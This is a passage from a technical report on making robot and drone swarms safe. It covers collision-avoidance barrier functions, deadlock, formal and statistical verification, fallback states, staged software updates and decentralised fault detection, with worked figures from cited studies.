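The limit applies only to movement along the line between the drones, so they may pass each other at full speed. Each drone calculates its own half from the distance to its neighbour, without needing to know the neighbour's plans. With several neighbours, it picks the velocity closest to its planned one that respects every limit. If every drone does this, no two come within 2 metres of each other, however large the swarm is.

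### What breaks the guarantee

The other drone may not follow the rule. Suppose an intruder flies at 2 metres a second towards a drone 3 metres away. The drone's half of the duty limits its approach to 0.42 metres a second but does not require it to retreat, so the intruder can hit it even if it hovers. To avoid a collision, the drone would have to recognise the intruder, take on the whole duty and back away at 1.17 metres a second, then faster as the gap narrowed.

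Short delays have little effect, but longer ones have a large effect. If the two drones start 5 metres apart and always close at the permitted speed, but act on old measurements of the distance, then by a simple calculation a half-second delay brings them to within 1.98 metres of each other, slightly less than the minimum. A one-second delay brings them to within 1.25 metres. A lower γ makes the drones slow down earlier and tolerate more delay, but it also makes them slower.

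Constant sensor errors are easy to allow for. If the minimum distance is 2 metres and both drones overestimate the distance between them by half a metre, they stop 1.5 metres apart. Raising the minimum to 2.5 metres corrects this. For disturbances such as wind, *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) requires the condition to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger ones.

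When random errors have no firm bound, some risk of collision remains, and it grows with the number of pairs of drones. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of a collision, found by adding up every pair's chance of breaching its safety margin and multiplying the total by the chance that the backup manoeuvre fails. If each pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of a breach during a flight and the backup fails 1% of the time, the limit is about 0.005% for ten drones (45 pairs) and 0.5% for 100 drones (4,950 pairs). Drones often need to agree on backup manoeuvres in advance too, since two that dodge to the same side may still collide.

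The simple rule also assumes that drones can change speed instantly. If each can brake at only 0.3 metres per second squared, two drones closing at 2.1 metres a second need 3.7 metres to stop. At 5 metres apart they have only 3. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore base the limit on braking:

v ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

where a₁ and a₂ are the two robots' greatest accelerations. The limit for the weak-braking drones is then 1.9 metres a second. Wang and colleagues also divide the duty in proportion to acceleration, so that nimble robots do more of the avoiding.

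A robot in a crowd may be able to satisfy each limit separately but not all of them together. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) simulated 6 to 12 robots crossing a square 5.2 metres wide. The robots had different thrust limits and could accelerate only along the direction they faced.

| How the robots shared the duty | Control steps with no permitted action | Runs that broke the safety distance |
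|---|---|---|
| Equally | 51% | 118 of 160 |
| In proportion to capability | 49% | 121 of 160 |
| By an optimised split | 6% | 24 of 160 |

Calculating the best split requires collecting every robot's state in one place, so the method suits a fleet better than a swarm. Even a central controller that chose all the robots' actions together found no permitted action in 5.6% of steps. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what a robot does when every available action breaks a limit.

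Another method ensures that a robot always has a permitted action. In Schildbach's *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025), a robot may make a move only if it could still brake safely to a stop afterwards. Every robot can work out the others' braking paths from their positions and speeds, so they don't need to communicate. Any two robots stay on opposite sides of an imaginary plane halfway between their braking paths, with a margin for their size. Schildbach proves that the robots never collide, assuming exact sensing, identical robots, synchronised clocks and no outside disturbance.

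These guarantees also assume that the robots start in safe positions. If a drone joins 1.8 metres from another, h is negative, and the barrier rule then requires the pair to separate at at least 0.21 metres a second. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety layer for groups that members can join or leave. The layer allows a temporary breach when the group changes, then restores safety. The researchers tested it on a platoon of miniature race cars.

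### Deadlock

A separation rule can cause deadlock, in which the rule holds a robot still before it has reached its goal. Deadlock can last forever because robots that stand still continue to satisfy the rule. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, each with a goal beyond the other. They slow down and stop 2 metres apart. Either could move sideways, but each chooses the permitted velocity closest to straight ahead, which is zero.

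Grover and colleagues proved that such a head-on pair always deadlocks, even if one robot's controller is more aggressive than the other's. Three real robots in their experiments also stopped short of their goals, and a person had to intervene. A small random push can free the robots, but they may get stuck again. The number of possible deadlock arrangements grows so quickly with the number of robots that engineers cannot test them all for a large swarm.

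A better remedy is to decide which robot gives way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives robots unequal preferences for yielding and derives conditions that rule out deadlock. The system in *FORMULA* (2026) intervenes only when the safety rule conflicts with the plan. In simulation, it shifted the target positions of four robots that would otherwise have stalled at a crossing, and they got through.

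Deadlock can become dangerous, because hovering drones use up their batteries and stopped robots can block an exit. A rule that applies to pairs of robots does not prevent a group from crowding an exit. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) proposes barrier functions for the density of a whole group, which could limit the number of robots near a door, but the method is still in development.

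### Learned barrier functions

Barrier functions are hard to write by hand for robots with complicated motion, so some researchers train neural networks to find them. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained one network to assess safety and another to steer. They used groups of eight simulated robots for training and groups of up to 1,024 for testing. The safety rate, meaning the share of robots that avoided collisions, was more than 80% in groups of over 1,000. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would have collided at least once in a run of about two minutes. In less crowded tests with obstacles, over 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals without a collision.

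A cautious hand-written rule was about as safe in the tests without obstacles, but it left many more robots short of their goals. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that rewarded robots for arriving, and nearly all of its robots reached their goals, but more of them collided. The GCBF+ robots reached their goals less often as crowding increased, probably because of deadlock. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) used GCBF+ only to keep robots apart from one another, because of deadlock near obstacles.

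Six real drones running GCBF+ swapped positions in 32 trials without a collision. The chance of a collision could be as high as 9% per trial, at 95% confidence. A single laptop calculated the commands for all the drones, so the trials did not test decentralised computing. The safety condition holds only if every robot follows the same learned policy, and nobody has formally verified the neural network.

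Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation*, extended the approach to mixed groups. Each robot's network receives a description of how its neighbours can change their motion at that moment. In simulations of 128 robots of four types, the safety rate was 98.9%, meaning that an average of 1.4 robots per run came too close to another. When the researchers trained the controller without car-like robots and then added them, the average safety rate was only about 86%. They also ran the controller on five physical robots, but left deadlock and formal guarantees for later work. Given these rates, a learned controller should serve as the complex planner, with a verified monitor to override it.

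### Choosing a safe state

The fallback has to suit the number of devices that may use it at once.

| Fallback | Why it suits one device | What can happen when many use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or hover | It removes most of the energy of a collision | Robots block exits, cars block roads, and drones run out of power together |
| Land immediately | It needs no route | Drones come down on whatever is below, including people |
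| Return to base | It clears the area | Paths cross and landing places run out |
| Pull over | It clears the traffic lane | Kerb space runs out and later cars stop in the lane |
| Carry on | It avoids a sudden change | An error in a shared plan affects everyone for longer |

The search-and-rescue framework gives each drone its own altitude corridor, because every drone may return to base at once if a shared radio hub fails. But if corridors are 5 metres apart and run from 30 to 120 metres up (invented figures), there are only 19. Landing places are also limited. If each pad can take one drone every 15 seconds and the batteries last ten more minutes, a pad can receive 40 drones, so a swarm of 1,000 needs 25 pads.

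An assessor can make the same comparison for any fallback, using the largest number of devices that one shared cause could affect. If they would not all fit, the designer can assign them different places or times in advance, so that they don't need to communicate in the emergency. A robotaxi that loses contact with its operator could drive slowly to the next place off the carriageway instead of stopping in traffic as the cars in Wuhan did. A fallback must never depend on the function whose failure triggered it, so the car must be able to drive there without the service it has lost.

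When the rest of the group relies on a device, the safest choice is often for it to fail operational, which means continuing in a reduced role after a fault. But this keeps a damaged machine in operation. A damaged drone may be useful as a relay over open ground, but it should leave if it is over a crowd.

### Staged updates

An operator who updates every device at once can put the same new fault into all of them. A staged update goes to a few devices first and to the rest only if those work well. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears once per 1,000 hours of driving, so a fleet of 1,000 cars would see it about once an hour. Ten cars driving for 24 hours would have only a 21% chance of revealing it, while 100 cars driving for 48 hours would have a 99% chance. The rarer the fault an operator wants to catch, the larger or longer the first stage has to be.

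Some faults appear only when most devices have the new version. If the new version sends cars down the same side street to avoid a jam, the street can hold ten of them but not 1,000. Other faults appear only while versions are mixed. Suppose robots with the old version move to their right to pass an oncoming robot, and those with the new version move to their left. When one of each meet, they move to the same side and still block each other. With 10% of the robots updated, 18% of pairs are mixed, and with half of them updated, about 50% are.

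Releasing updates in stages also delays urgent repairs. While an operator tests a security patch on 1% of a fleet, attackers can still exploit the flaw in the other 99%. Operators should update the monitor and fallback separately from the planner, so that one bad release cannot disable both the planner and its protection.

### Deliberate variety

Some operators could go further and permanently run different software versions on different devices. Suppose each version has a 1% chance a year of a fault that stops every device running it. If 1,000 devices share one version, there is a 1% chance that all of them stop. With four independent versions on 250 devices each, the chance that at least one group stops rises to about 4%, but the chance that 500 or more devices stop falls to about 0.06%. The average number stopped is ten a year either way. Using several versions replaces rare, large failures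 with more frequent, smaller ones, which helps when stopping 1,000 devices does much more than four times the harm of stopping 250. The benefit disappears if all four versions contain the same mistake, for example because their developers misread the same requirement.

Robots in a swarm can differ in behaviour as well as software. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, argues that a swarm whose robots all follow the same strategy may work well in a narrow range of conditions and badly outside it. Hunt proposes that designers choose how traits such as boldness, activity and sociability vary across the swarm, for instance by combining a majority of steady patrol drones with a few that respond quickly. This design method draws on animal groups, and the paper does not measure how much safer such a swarm would be.

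The evidence is stronger for variety that serves a specific purpose. Spreading the disconnection thresholds of German solar inverters reduced a known risk, and unequal preferences for yielding can prevent deadlock. But difference alone is not enough, since making one robot more aggressive did not prevent the head-on deadlock that Grover and colleagues analysed.

The effect of mixing different robots depends on how they differ. In Sah and Keshavan's simulations with the optimised split, the share of steps with no permitted action was 6.2% when thrust limits varied fourfold, against 6.0% when the robots were identical. An unfamiliar type of robot caused far more problems for Kim and colleagues' learned controller, and Schildbach's proof does not apply to mixed robots. Variety also adds to the testing, because each version has to work alongside itself and every other version. Four versions make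 ten kinds of pairing to test, compared with one for a single version.

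## Verifying collective behaviour before deployment

Engineers disagree about whether they can verify a self-organising swarm well enough for safety-critical work. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue that systems which rely on emergence should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems. They also describe the opposite view, that swarms are intrinsically unsuitable wherever high integrity matters. The objection is that no robot's code specifies the desired collective behaviour, so engineers cannot check for it by inspecting the code.

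Without such code, an assessor can use methods that cover every behaviour of a very simple model, or methods that sample a few behaviours of something closer to the real swarm.

### Checking every possible behaviour

A model checker is a program that tests a requirement against every possible sequence of states in a model. If the requirement fails, the program gives a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it. A simulation shows only the sequences that occur when it is run. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, consider testing and simulation alone insufficient to certify autonomous robots.

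Someone first has to write the requirement in a formal language. *On formal specification of emergent behaviours in swarm robotic systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) was probably the first paper to do this for a swarm. It used temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

The main obstacle is the number of states. If each robot can be in ten states, ten robots have ten billion combinations. The table assumes a program that checks a million combinations a second.

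| Robots | Combinations | Time to check them all | Combinations if only the counts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 92,378 |
| 20 | 100 billion billion | 3 million years | 10 million |

The last column shows the usual remedy, a population model like the one described earlier, which records only the number of robots in each state. This loses some information. For example, a count of turning robots cannot show that three of them are turning in the same doorway, unless "in the doorway" is one of the model's states.

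Scripted formations avoid the problem because the drones make no choices. A show with 500 drones has 124,750 pairs of drones. Checking the planned distance between every pair at each tenth of a second of a ten-minute show takes about 750 million simple calculations, which a laptop can do quickly. This verifies the plan, but it doesn't verify that the crew loaded it correctly or placed it over the right part of the lake.

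### A rule that works for two robots but not three

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, in which a robot makes a U-turn when it has too few neighbours in radio range. They modelled the robots on a small grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot faces one of four directions and is either driving normally or trying to rejoin the group. It counts as in contact if another robot occupies one of the eight squares around it.

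On a five-by-five grid, a robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 combined states, three have 8 million, and ten would have about 10²³.

The requirement was that any robot that loses contact eventually regains it. When all the robots moved at the same time, two robots met this requirement on every grid tested, but three robots failed on every grid. In one counterexample, two robots drive north, one behind the other. A third starts beside them heading south and loses contact after one step. It turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it stays one square out of range for ever. The two in front keep going because each still has a neighbour in range.

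Neither doubling the radio range nor requiring two neighbours instead of one fixed the problem. Dixon and colleagues then ran a separate simulation from the starting positions in the counterexamples and saw the same kinds of failure. The alpha algorithm's designers already knew that it could lose robots in this way and had written an improved version, called beta. Finding this known flaw with the model checker is a good test of the method.

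The successful two-robot check depends on an assumption about timing. Dixon and colleagues first let the robots move at different rates, which seemed more realistic, but then even two robots could lose each other permanently. They discounted these failures because the model allowed one robot to take hundreds of steps while the other waited. Making the robots take turns also caused failures, because a robot had to wait its turn before reacting to a lost connection. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so the researchers judged simultaneous movement to be the best approximation.

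Assuming nearly equal speed is reasonable for healthy robots, but a robot with a worn motor may not keep up. A safety case that relies on the passing verification result should therefore make nearly equal speed a requirement and include monitoring of it during operation.

With four or more robots, the requirement would be too weak. Two pairs could drive apart indefinitely, and the model checker would report no violation as long as each robot stayed in contact with its partner.

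### Calculating how likely a failure is

When robots turn at random, it is nearly always possible for one to enter the exit zone at some point, so an assessor needs to know how probable this is. Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM, calculate that probability from the chance of each step.

In an invented example, a robot on the open floor has a 1% chance each second of wandering into the margin around a fire exit. Each second in the margin, it has a 50% chance of returning to the open floor and a 10% chance of entering the forbidden zone in front of the door. Otherwise it stays in the margin. Adding up the probabilities of all routes into the forbidden zone gives a 28% chance that the robot enters it within 200 seconds. If five robots move independently, the chance that at least one enters the zone in that time is 80%.

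These results are exact for the model, but small errors in its inputs can change them substantially. If the robot's chance of wandering into the margin is actually 2% per second, its chance of reaching the forbidden zone rises from 28% to 48%.

When a swarm is too large for its behaviour to be calculated exactly, *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) combines simulations of individual robots with statistical verification to estimate how likely a group behaviour is. This avoids building every combination of states, but the estimate has a margin of error and the simulations may miss very rare events.

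### Verifying a swarm of any size

A swarm that passes verification with three robots may fail with four. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gives the example of ten flying robots that keep formation until an eleventh joins. Since operators add robots and lose them to faults, a result for one fixed size may not cover a whole mission. Checking every size separately would never end, and no program can determine, for all possible systems, whether a swarm behaves correctly at every size.

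For some swarms, a single check can cover every swarm size. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) models one or a few robots individually and combines all the others into a single abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states are occupied by at least one of those robots, but not how many robots are in each. If each robot has ten possible states, the abstract robot has at most 1,023 combinations, whether it represents 20 robots or 20,000. Modelling one robot individually raises the maximum to 10,230, before counting the states of the surroundings.

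If this model meets the requirement, so does every larger swarm that follows the same rules. If the model fails, a real swarm may still meet the requirement, because the model also includes behaviour that no real swarm could produce. For example, robots in the model can keep leaving the storage racks forever without any returning, which would take infinitely many robots. In some cases, Kouvaros and Lomuscio can also identify a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which swarms need no separate check.

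Many useful group behaviours appear only above a minimum swarm size. For example, the e-pucks need a group of at least five to travel to a beacon. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* presents a method for searching for a threshold size above which every swarm meets the requirement. The paper proves that the method always gives a correct answer for the class of swarms it defines, and applies the method to the beta algorithm. The threshold found need not be the smallest, so a smaller swarm may also meet the requirement.

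Some safety requirements have no such threshold because they fail when the group gets too large. The e-puck swarm, for example, becomes less reliable as robots are added. The method also assumes identical robots that move at the same time on a finite grid. The model does not cover a robot that transmits false data unless the engineer includes that behaviour in the rules for every robot.

### The cloakroom at four levels

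Abeywickrama and colleagues studied the cloakroom using a formal model, two simulators and real robots. Five robots searched an arena 3.7 metres square for three carriers and took them to a delivery area along one wall. The robots moved largely at random for 200 seconds. The main requirement was the fire-exit rule described earlier, which allows no robots in the forbidden zone and at most one in the margin.

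The simpler simulator ran 1,000 trials. Its robots recognised every object perfectly, and carriers disappeared on delivery. The more realistic simulator ran 10 trials. It included gravity, friction and sensor noise, and used the same code as the real robots. The real robots completed five trials, and overhead cameras tracked their positions.

The formal model had six states for each robot: searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding a collision during each of those activities. Abeywickrama and colleagues averaged the simulation data over all the trials, sorted the probabilities into five levels and entered them into PRISM. They then checked about 55 properties.

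Both simulators and the real robots broke the fire-exit rule. In the model built from the simpler simulator, a robot was in the forbidden zone for 14 of the 200 one-second steps, and a counterexample reached the zone at step 11. The more realistic simulator and the real robots gave these averages:

| Situation | Realistic simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
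| More than one robot in the margin | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the margin | 31 s | 80 s |

All the methods showed that the design was unsafe, but they gave different estimates of how unsafe it was. The time in the forbidden zone rose from 14 seconds to 46 and then 73 as the tests became more realistic. The simpler simulator had by far the most trials, yet its figure was furthest from the real one. Running more trials reduces random error but does not correct a wrong assumption built into all of them.

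The realistic simulator differed most from the real robots in how long it took for two or more robots to be in the margin together. This took four times as long in reality, so simulators may be worst at predicting how robots gather. But with only 10 simulated trials and five real ones, some of the difference could be chance. The cameras also lost track of robots under carriers. Positions were available only 79% to 90% of the time, and one robot went unseen for almost 23 seconds.

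The formal model's probabilities came from the simulators and include their errors, so the model is not independent evidence. Averaging over trials can also hide rare events. If robots blocked the exit for a whole trial once in 1,000 trials, the average blockage would be only 0.2 seconds per trial. An assessor should look at the worst trials as well as the average.

The model was still useful for finding design problems. In the data from the simpler simulator, robots avoided collisions more often than they did their task, which could leave them endlessly dodging one another. The swarm also broke the limit on robots standing still, although the researchers checked this only in that simulator.

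One real robot in front of the exit proves that the swarm can break the rule. If all the methods had found no violation, the evidence would have been much weaker, because five trials without a violation would not prove that the swarm always follows the rule.

### Which failures to simulate

The cloakroom trials used healthy robots. Adding faults greatly increases the number of cases to test. If each of 25 robots can fail in six ways, there are 150 cases with one failed robot, 10,800 with two and almost 500,000 with three, even before varying when the failures happen.

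Test plans usually cover only some of the possible combinations of failures. Milner and colleagues tested four kinds of failure in their simulated warehouse, each with one, two and three failed robots, for a total of 12 cases. Allowing different kinds of failure in the same run would add 22 more. These mixed cases matter if, for example, a robot with a dead motor blocks a corridor just as another loses the sensor it needs to go round it.

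Random testing can easily miss a dangerous combination of failures. Zhu and colleagues ran five trials with eight real robots and made some fail at random. In one trial, both flying robots failed and the remaining ground robots could not continue the mission. Suppose, for illustration, that three of the eight robots fail at random in each trial. There is about an 11% chance that both flying robots are among them, so five trials would miss this combination more than half the time. An engineer who knows that the mission depends on the flying robots can test their joint failure directly.

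Testing only the cases that look worst is not enough, because more failures do not always make a swarm perform worse. O'Keeffe tested 72 combinations of swarm size, layout, navigation method, fault type and share of faulty robots. Robots that failed outside the narrow corridors sometimes helped the others by reducing traffic. A swarm might therefore pass a test with six failed robots but fail one with three that stopped in worse places.

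Automated testing can search for conditions that make robots in a swarm collide. The program scores each test run, for example by the smallest distance between any two robots, then makes small changes to the runs that came closest to a collision. If one in 100,000 possible settings causes a crash, 10,000 random runs would miss it about 90% of the time, but a guided search can move towards it by keeping changes that reduce the distance. SwarmFuzz, a testing tool for drone swarms, searches for cases where sending false satellite positioning signals to one drone makes another drone crash.

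A guided search works only if the score changes gradually as a failure approaches. It would not help much with the data centres that disconnected at the third voltage dip, since nothing visible happened at the second. It also does not measure how common failures are, because it is designed to find unusual runs. Estimating their frequency requires a separate set of runs that represents normal use.

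### What a series of clean runs proves

If a swarm completes n independent, representative runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n per run, with 95% confidence. This is because a swarm with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing all n runs without failing, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
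|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because 3/n is too high for so few runs. Five clean trials with the real cloakroom robots would therefore not have ruled out that almost half of all runs break the rule. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the engineers repair the fault, they cannot delete that run and keep the other 299, because those runs tested the old version.

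The rule applies only to the conditions tested. If 15 of the 300 runs took place in a crowded room, the upper limit on the failure rate in crowded rooms is about 18%, not 1%. A thousand simulated runs likewise put a limit only on the failure rate in simulation, and they can't reveal failures caused by wheel slip if the simulator leaves it out.

Changing the size of the group can matter even more. If 300 runs without a failure put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for ten robots, the limit for 50 robots in the same room depends on what causes the failure.

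| Cause of failure | Possible groups among 10 robots | Possible groups among 50 robots | Limit for 50 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot fails alone | 10 | 50 | 5% |
| Two robots meet | 45 | 1,225 | 24% |
| Three robots meet | 120 | 19,600 | 81% |

This calculation assumes that every pair or trio is equally likely to cause a failure and that crowding does not increase the risk further. Even under these assumptions, the same 300 runs could support a limit of 5% or 81%. An assessor who does not know how a failure arises should test at the largest size the operator will use, and also at smaller sizes if the group needs a minimum number of members.

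### What learned controllers add

Dixon and colleagues based their model on a diagram of the robot's states that the rule's designers had drawn. A neural network has no such diagram, and its inputs vary continuously. One way to verify such a network is to calculate the range of outputs that a given range of inputs can produce.

For example, a hypothetical controller sets a robot's speed to 0.2 times the distance to the nearest robot, minus 0.1 for each neighbour, and never below zero. If that distance is at most 3 metres, the speed cannot exceed 0.6 metres a second, however many neighbours the robot has. A neural network contains many more steps, but software can combine their ranges in the same way.

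The ranges widen when robots keep reacting to one another. If the uncertainty in a robot's position starts at 1 centimetre and grows by 10% at each step, it exceeds a metre after 49 steps. The calculation may then fail to rule out a collision that could never happen. A speed limit for one robot is therefore easier to verify than the safety of a whole mission.

Researchers more often test learned swarms by example. Jin and colleagues removed robots from swarms controlled by PhySwarm in simulations of three tasks, and the remaining robots reorganised themselves without retraining. They describe these trials as "representative perturbation tests rather than an exhaustive worst-case fault-tolerance guarantee". That caution is justified, because they show only four failure cases for each task and the failed robots stop taking part. Such failures are closer to the complete failures that hardly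 slowed the e-pucks than to the partial failures that trapped them.

Jin and colleagues also ran the same system with larger groups. They mainly judged whether the swarm kept its overall pattern, such as a line through a corridor. A swarm can keep its pattern while a few robots collide, so a safety assessor would also need the number of collisions at each group size.

Some work from 2026 verifies behaviour over shorter periods. Phillips, Tran and Bradley flew drones that repeatedly checked only the next 4 seconds of flight, which left little time for uncertainty to grow. Sah and Keshavan calculate whether a robot has any permitted action at a given moment. Neither method predicts what the whole group will do over a mission, and robots that are safe at every moment can still end up in deadlock.

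### Are emergent systems harder to validate?

The claim that swarms are no harder to validate than other complex systems has some support. Because a swarm's robots are identical and follow few rules, it is possible to count robots instead of tracking each one, or to verify swarms of every size at once. These shortcuts are not available for a conventional system with a hundred different parts. The mathematical limits on verifying a swarm of any size also apply to other systems with an unlimited number of parts, so they are not specific to emergence.

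Engineers can often verify a conventional system by checking each part and then the connections between parts. O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019), in *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, took this approach with large swarms of simple robots and small groups of autonomous sea vessels. They verified the design of each machine first, then checked the swarm's properties against the combined specifications. This works only if the specifications include the interactions that matter, and robots in a swarm can affect one another indirectly through their surroundings, such as a crowd, a doorway or a patch of shade.

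Winfield and colleagues argue that a swarm-level design error can only be an error in the specification, because no other part of the design describes the group's behaviour. An example is the requirement that two pairs of robots driving apart would pass. But the three-robot failure shows that this definition is too narrow, because the specification was clear and the rule failed to meet it in a way that appeared only in a group.

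Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour is also harder to specify for swarms, because the robots often cannot tell when their task is complete and success may be statistical rather than definite. They wrote that most of the tools needed to assure a dependable swarm did not yet exist.

Engineers can now prove some properties of some swarms, so a dependable swarm is possible in principle. But they cannot show with existing tools that a swarm operating among the public is as easy to validate as a conventional machine. Even with only five robots in a small arena, the estimates of time spent in front of the fire exit differed by a factor of five.

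Designers can narrow that gap by choosing rules that are easy to verify. In the cloakroom, the first version of the simpler simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, so a robot went straight from picking one up to searching again. The designers added the state after the verification engineers pointed this out, and the two teams now plan to review the robots' states together before anyone builds the next simulator.

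## Detecting faults and intervening during operation

Tests before deployment cannot predict which robot's wheel motor will wear out, or when. The swarm or its operator has to detect the fault during operation, diagnose it and act, preferably before other robots queue behind the stalled one.

A robot can detect some of its own faults. For example, a wheel sensor can show that the wheel is turning more slowly than the controller commanded. But *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) gives examples of faults that a robot cannot detect in itself, such as a dead battery, a short circuit on the main board or frozen software. A robot with a broken radio may detect the fault but have no way to report it. Researchers have therefore developed several ways for robots to detect faults in one another.

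### Silence as an alarm

The simplest method copies fireflies. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* summarises work by Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo at a robotics laboratory in Brussels. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to its neighbours' until the whole group flashes together. When a robot fails completely, it stops flashing, and its neighbours detect the missing flashes. In the trials, as Millard describes them, a working robot then drove to the failed one and gripped it to simulate a repair, and the failed robot resumed work 15 seconds later. Groups that could repair themselves in this simulated way survived fairly high failure rates.

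The method runs on real robots without a central computer. It would miss the worn motor, because a robot that cannot drive can still flash on time. That kind of failure trapped the e-pucks on their way to the beacon, whereas the kind the method catches barely delayed them.

### Comparing a neighbour with a healthy copy

Millard gave each robot a simulator and a copy of its neighbours' control program. Every five seconds, the robot simulates 30 times how a healthy robot would have moved from a neighbour's position and heading five seconds earlier. The simulator adds random sensor and motor errors, so the 30 end points form a patch on the floor. If the real neighbour is outside the patch, the robot classes it as faulty. For example, a neighbour with a weak right wheel veers to the right and ends up outside.

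Millard tested the method on ten simulated e-pucks, one of them faulty:

| Fault | Checks of the faulty robot that detected it (median) |
|---|---|
| Both wheel motors dead | 99% |
| One wheel at half speed | 99% |
| Corrupted status messages | 97% |
| Motors cut out for two seconds at a time | 95% |
| Control program changes state at random | 93% |
| Robot cannot sense its neighbours | 80% |
| Robot has a blind spot in front | 56% |

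The faults at the bottom are hard to detect because they change the robot's movement only slightly. Detection also depends on the task. These robots were always supposed to be moving, so a stationary one was suspicious. A cloakroom robot waiting at a counter looks the same whether or not its motors work, until it is due to leave.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. It flagged healthy robots as faulty in about 25% of checks, and errors in measuring a neighbour's position or heading made this worse.

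### Flagging rare behaviour

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) presents a method that detects faults without a model of healthy behaviour. Each robot describes every neighbour by six yes-or-no features, such as whether it is moving and whether it turns when other robots are near. An algorithm based on the immune system's tolerance of the body's own abundant cells then treats common descriptions as normal and rare ones as abnormal. The robots collect these judgements for nine seconds and exchange votes for one second, and a verdict needs more than five votes.

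Tarapore and colleagues simulated 20 robots, one of them faulty, in four simple group tasks. The swarm correctly identified robots with motor faults, and with two of the three kinds of proximity-sensor fault, for 89% of the time on average. In the third kind, the proximity sensors detected nothing, and the swarm identified the faulty robot for only 55% of the time, partly because healthy neighbours moved out of its way. When the robots searched for objects and carried them home, they seldom used the sensor that measures distances to other robots. The swarm therefore almost never noticed a fault in that sensor, and such a fault stays undetected until the robot needs the sensor.

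The swarm classified healthy robots correctly 97% to 99% of the time, and it performed well when all the robots changed task. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen later reported reliable detection on seven real robots in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection* (2019).

The method, like voting on false reports, fails when most robots share a fault. If most motors are worn, slow movement counts as normal and the healthy robots look abnormal. Even two robots with the same fault may hide it. According to Millard, an earlier version of the method accepted any behaviour that an observer saw in more than one neighbour.

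Millard's method compares each robot with a simulation of a healthy one instead of with its neighbours, and it detected faults in at least 90% of checks even when six of the ten robots had faults of random types. But the simulation runs a copy of the robots' control program, so a bug in that program would appear in the simulation too and look normal. To catch a fault that the whole group shares, an operator needs a fixed limit to compare the group with, such as the cloakroom's limit on the share of robots standing still.

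Some faults, such as a loose connection that can briefly corrupt a robot's data, disappear before either method has gathered enough evidence. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, robots in a temporary hierarchy set up a backup communication route to their leader before any fault occurs. Each robot compares the information that arrives by the two routes. If the two differ too much, the robot uses the backup until the fault has passed. This method worked in formations of 20 robots, but it assumes that the leader has no fault.

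### How many alarms are real

In a hypothetical swarm of 1,000 robots, each robot undergoes a check every minute, and a check wrongly flags a healthy robot 0.1% of the time. The 60,000 checks an hour produce 60 false alarms. If each robot fails once in 1,000 hours on average, there is also one real fault an hour. Even if the checks catch every fault, only one alarm in 61 is real, and an operator used to dismissing false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

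Both methods also had false-alarm rates much higher than 0.1%. At Millard's rate of 25%, the same checks would produce 15,000 false alarms an hour. At Tarapore and colleagues' rate of 1% to 3%, the swarm would wrongly suspect 10 to 30 of its 1,000 robots at any moment.

Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm can help greatly. The table assumes that each rule still catches every real fault.

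| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms an hour | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 60 | 2% |
| Two checks in a row, with independent errors | 0.06 | 94% |
| Two of three neighbours agree, with independent errors | 0.18 | 85% |
| Two checks in a row, when one error in ten repeats | 6 | 14% |

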